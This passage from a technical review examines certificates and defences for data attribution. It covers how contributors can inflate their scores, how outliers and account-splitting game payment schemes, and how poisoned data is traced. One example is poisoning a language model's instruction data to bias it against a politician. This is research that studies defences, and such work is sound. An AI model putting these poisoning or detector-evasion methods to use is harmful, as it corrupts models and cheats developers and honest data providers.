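| Training images | Condition number | Its square root | Constant, ordinary distance | Constant, new distance | Reduction |
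|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 271,000 | about 520 | 7.71 × 10⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁶ | 76-fold |
| 5,000 | 185,000 | about 430 | 1.48 × 10⁹ | 4.89 × 10⁵ | 3,015-fold |

The reduction is about a seventh of the square root of the condition number in the first experiment and seven times the square root in the second. The condition number is therefore a poor predictor of how large the reduction will be.

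The reductions also don't show that the scores became more robust, because the two constants are in different units. Doubling every feature, with λ adjusted to match, would leave the scores and the new distance unchanged but double all ordinary distances, so the ratio between the constants would halve. Changing the distance also changes which edits the certificate covers. If the smallest eigenvalue is the damping constant, a change of size ε under the new distance can be about 5ε under the ordinary distance in the most common direction, but only 0.01ε in the rarest. The new certificate works partly because it covers only much smaller changes in the directions to which the scores are most sensitive.

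Li, Li and Chen plot the share of certified pairs against ε but don't state the ε at which it is 68.7%. Their formulas imply an upper limit on it. A score is at most √s(z_test) · √s(z), and the half-width of its interval is 2εR times that amount, so once ε reaches 1/(2R), all intervals for a test image overlap unless the cap applies to that image. A constant of 1.01 × 10⁶ requires R to be at least about 71, so ε must have been below about 0.007.

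With 50,000 images, an ε of 0.007 allows a total movement of 350. Moving one image from one edge of the training data to the opposite edge would use at least 142 of that total, so the certificate could cover at most two such replacements. If a provider altered 1% of the data, or 500 images, each could move by an average of 0.7, which is about 1% of R. These are upper limits, and the ε for the 68.7% figure must have been smaller.

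### The certified model is convex

Li, Li and Chen used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layer on CIFAR-10. That layer has 512 inputs and 10 outputs, so it has 5,120 weights and 10 biases, the 5,130 parameters mentioned above. Yadav and colleagues attacked the same frozen-feature design, and its training loss is convex. The 68.7% is therefore a result for a linear classifier, and the problem of retraining reaching a different solution did not arise.

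Li, Li and Chen trained one network with more than one layer, a two-layer perceptron on MNIST, but they report no certificate for it. In a removal test on this network, removing the highest-scoring images raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones. This suggests that the scores were informative, but not that their order would stay the same if the data changed. On CIFAR-10, removing the highest-scoring images did not consistently lower accuracy, so a certified ranking on that dataset may be stable without identifying the most useful images.

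The certificate could be computed for a network trained in full. The covariance matrix for all of a ResNet-18's parameters, about 11 million, would be too large, but TRAK's random projection would shrink it. However, because the calculation holds the weights fixed, it would measure only how the scores respond to a change in C. It would leave out the effect of retraining on the gradients, which the two extra terms in the convex kernel were meant to capture. In the four-number model, those terms account for the entire width of the interval because the Hessian is always 1.

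A direct test would alter the data within the permitted distance, retrain, and count how many certified pairs keep their order. Li, Li and Chen don't report such a test for either model. For the linear classifier it would take little computation, and it would show how much holding the weights fixed matters in the convex case. For a network, the same experiment would need several random seeds.

### Changes that attackers make

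Even a perfect version of this certificate would not stop a contributor from making its own examples look more helpful. The interval covers the score of a fixed example when the rest of the data change, but a dishonest contributor changes the example being scored. In the model with 250 copies of each number, changing one copy of 1 to −1 is a Wasserstein change of 0.002. The interval for the value 1 is then −6 ± 0.01, and the unaltered copies stay within it. But the altered example's score moves to −9.99, which makes it look much more helpful, so a dishonest contributor can overtake honest ones even though their scores barely change.

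The limit of √s(z_test) · d applies to the altered example, but d can be large even when the edit looks small. For instance, Koh and Liang's invisible edits moved images in directions where the training data hardly vary. The new distance counts such movement as very large, so these edits would use up far more of the permitted change than their appearance suggests. Wang and colleagues limit how much their attacks change the input, so a certificate against these attacks would have to translate a limit on pixels into a limit on gradients.

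The Outlier Attack can also undermine the certificate by creating examples with large gradients. The constant K uses R, the radius of the existing training data, but the kernel gets steeper farther out, so an example outside that radius can change other scores by more than the certificate allows. If the developer recalculates R with the outlier included, everyone's interval gets wider. Self-influence is at most n under this formula, so R can rise to 224 with 50,000 images. A single contributor might therefore widen all the intervals up to about threefold and prevent the developer from certifying many honest rankings.

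The certificate does not cover model-side attacks. When a developer fine-tunes on licensed books or changes a classifier's weights to promote one image, the original training data stay the same, so the Wasserstein distance is zero. The developer could use the altered model's gradients and covariance matrix to calculate valid intervals around the manipulated scores.

### Self-influence as a screen for bad data

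Li, Li and Chen also used self-influence to find mislabelled images, after changing 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels. The AUROC was 0.970, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher self-influence than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97% of the time. On average, mislabelled images scored about five times as high.

Checking the top 20% of images, or 10,000 images, would find 94.1% of the wrong labels, or about 4,700 errors. More than half of the flagged images would therefore be correctly labelled. This is fine if a person then checks each one, but not if the developer refuses to pay for any flagged image. The calculation uses gradients of the loss, so an image that the model fits badly tends to score high regardless of the covariance matrix. Comparing self-influence with a ranking by loss alone would show how much the new geometry contributes.

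Self-influence might also flag images altered by the Outlier Attack, but changed labels are much easier to detect than edits by someone who knows the data will be screened. Attackers can evade a detector even in simple models. Rubinstein and Hopkins present a class of poisoning attacks that would fool detection based on ordinary influence functions, though their rescaled version, which corrects the ordinary version's underestimates in high dimensions, would detect them.

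### Certificates that follow the training run

A certificate for a network trained in full has to account for every training step. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this for predictions. For each parameter, it keeps a range guaranteed to contain the parameter's value whatever permitted changes an attacker makes to the data. At each step, it computes the largest and smallest possible gradients over the current ranges and uses them to update the ranges. The method doesn't require a convex loss or convergence, but it holds the starting weights and training procedure fixed.

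The computed ranges tend to grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose an attacker can set the 10 in the four-number model to anything between 9 and 11, and training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.25. The range of values θ can take is never wider than 0.5. The simplest calculation, however, treats the θ being updated and the θ inside the gradient as independent. Its range is 0.125 wide after one step, 0.28 after two and about 43 after twenty. The calculation does not account for the way training pulls altered runs back together in a convex model.

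More exact methods are much slower. For a support vector machine with 10 parameters and 128 training examples, Sosnin and colleagues reduced the total width of the ranges from 340 to 15, but the calculation took 54 minutes instead of 2 seconds. With the fast method, they obtained useful limits on the error of a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, trained in full to predict household electricity use. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees. For larger image networks, which classified eye scans and predicted steering angles, they trained only the final dense layers.

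Using these ranges to certify attribution scores would require bounding the scores over all the possible final parameters. This seems feasible with the same kind of calculation for scores that are plain products of gradients. It would be harder for scores that use an inverse Hessian, because the inverse's entries can become extremely large if some parameters in the range make the Hessian nearly singular. There appears to be no published attempt at either.

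### Copies and extra accounts

Providers can also gain without altering any example, by copying their data or splitting it between several accounts. Suppose the data of two providers are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each provider has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the first provider splits its data between two accounts and all three parts are needed, each part gets 1/3, and the first provider's total rises to 2/3. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses this example to prove that no payment rule can always pay accounts their exact Shapley values and also prevent providers from gaining by splitting.

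The defence groups examples that look like copies of each other and calculates values for the groups instead of the accounts. On synthetic classification tasks, providers who spread exact or near copies over several accounts earned 1.74 times their honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times under the defence. The defence cannot link two accounts that hold different data unless the developer has other evidence that they belong to the same provider. The proofs don't rely on convexity, but the image experiment again used a frozen ResNet-18.

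### Defences tested on deep networks

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for tracing poisoned data on ResNet-18 networks, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The method starts from one test image that the network misclassifies because of the poisoning. The defender computes every training image's influence on that prediction, then gives the test image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and computes the scores again. Poisoned images tend to lose influence under every such change, while clean images show no consistent pattern. The defender removes the images whose scores drop sharply under nearly all the changes and retrains the network.

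*Δ-Influence* tested three attacks on each dataset and counted a defence as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Its method succeeded in all six cases. Removing images by their ordinary influence scores, computed with EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, succeeded in three. Single scores were less reliable. The AUROC for finding poisoned images ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 with TRAK and from 0.57 to 0.94 with EK-FAC. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

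Against Witches' Brew, an attack that makes invisible edits to images and keeps their labels, the successful defence removed about 97 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, along with roughly 2,800 clean ones. Removing the 97 was enough to stop the attack, while removing the other 403 had no effect on it. Losing 2,800 of 50,000 images hardly affects accuracy, but a payment scheme that treated them all as fraudulent would penalise many honest contributors.

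*f-INE* (2025) addresses the randomness between training runs that makes network scores unreliable. In a test with a language model, it was used to find training instructions written to make the model more negative about Joe Biden. It placed more than 60% of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% for a random order. These scores are also computed for behaviour that someone has already noticed.

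A contributor who only wants more money need not cause any wrong predictions, so the developer would have no error to trace. Filtering out unusual updates doesn't help much either, as the federated-learning test in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* showed. If an update or example looks ordinary but earns too much, the developer could detect it only by measuring its value, which is the measurement the contributor is attacking.
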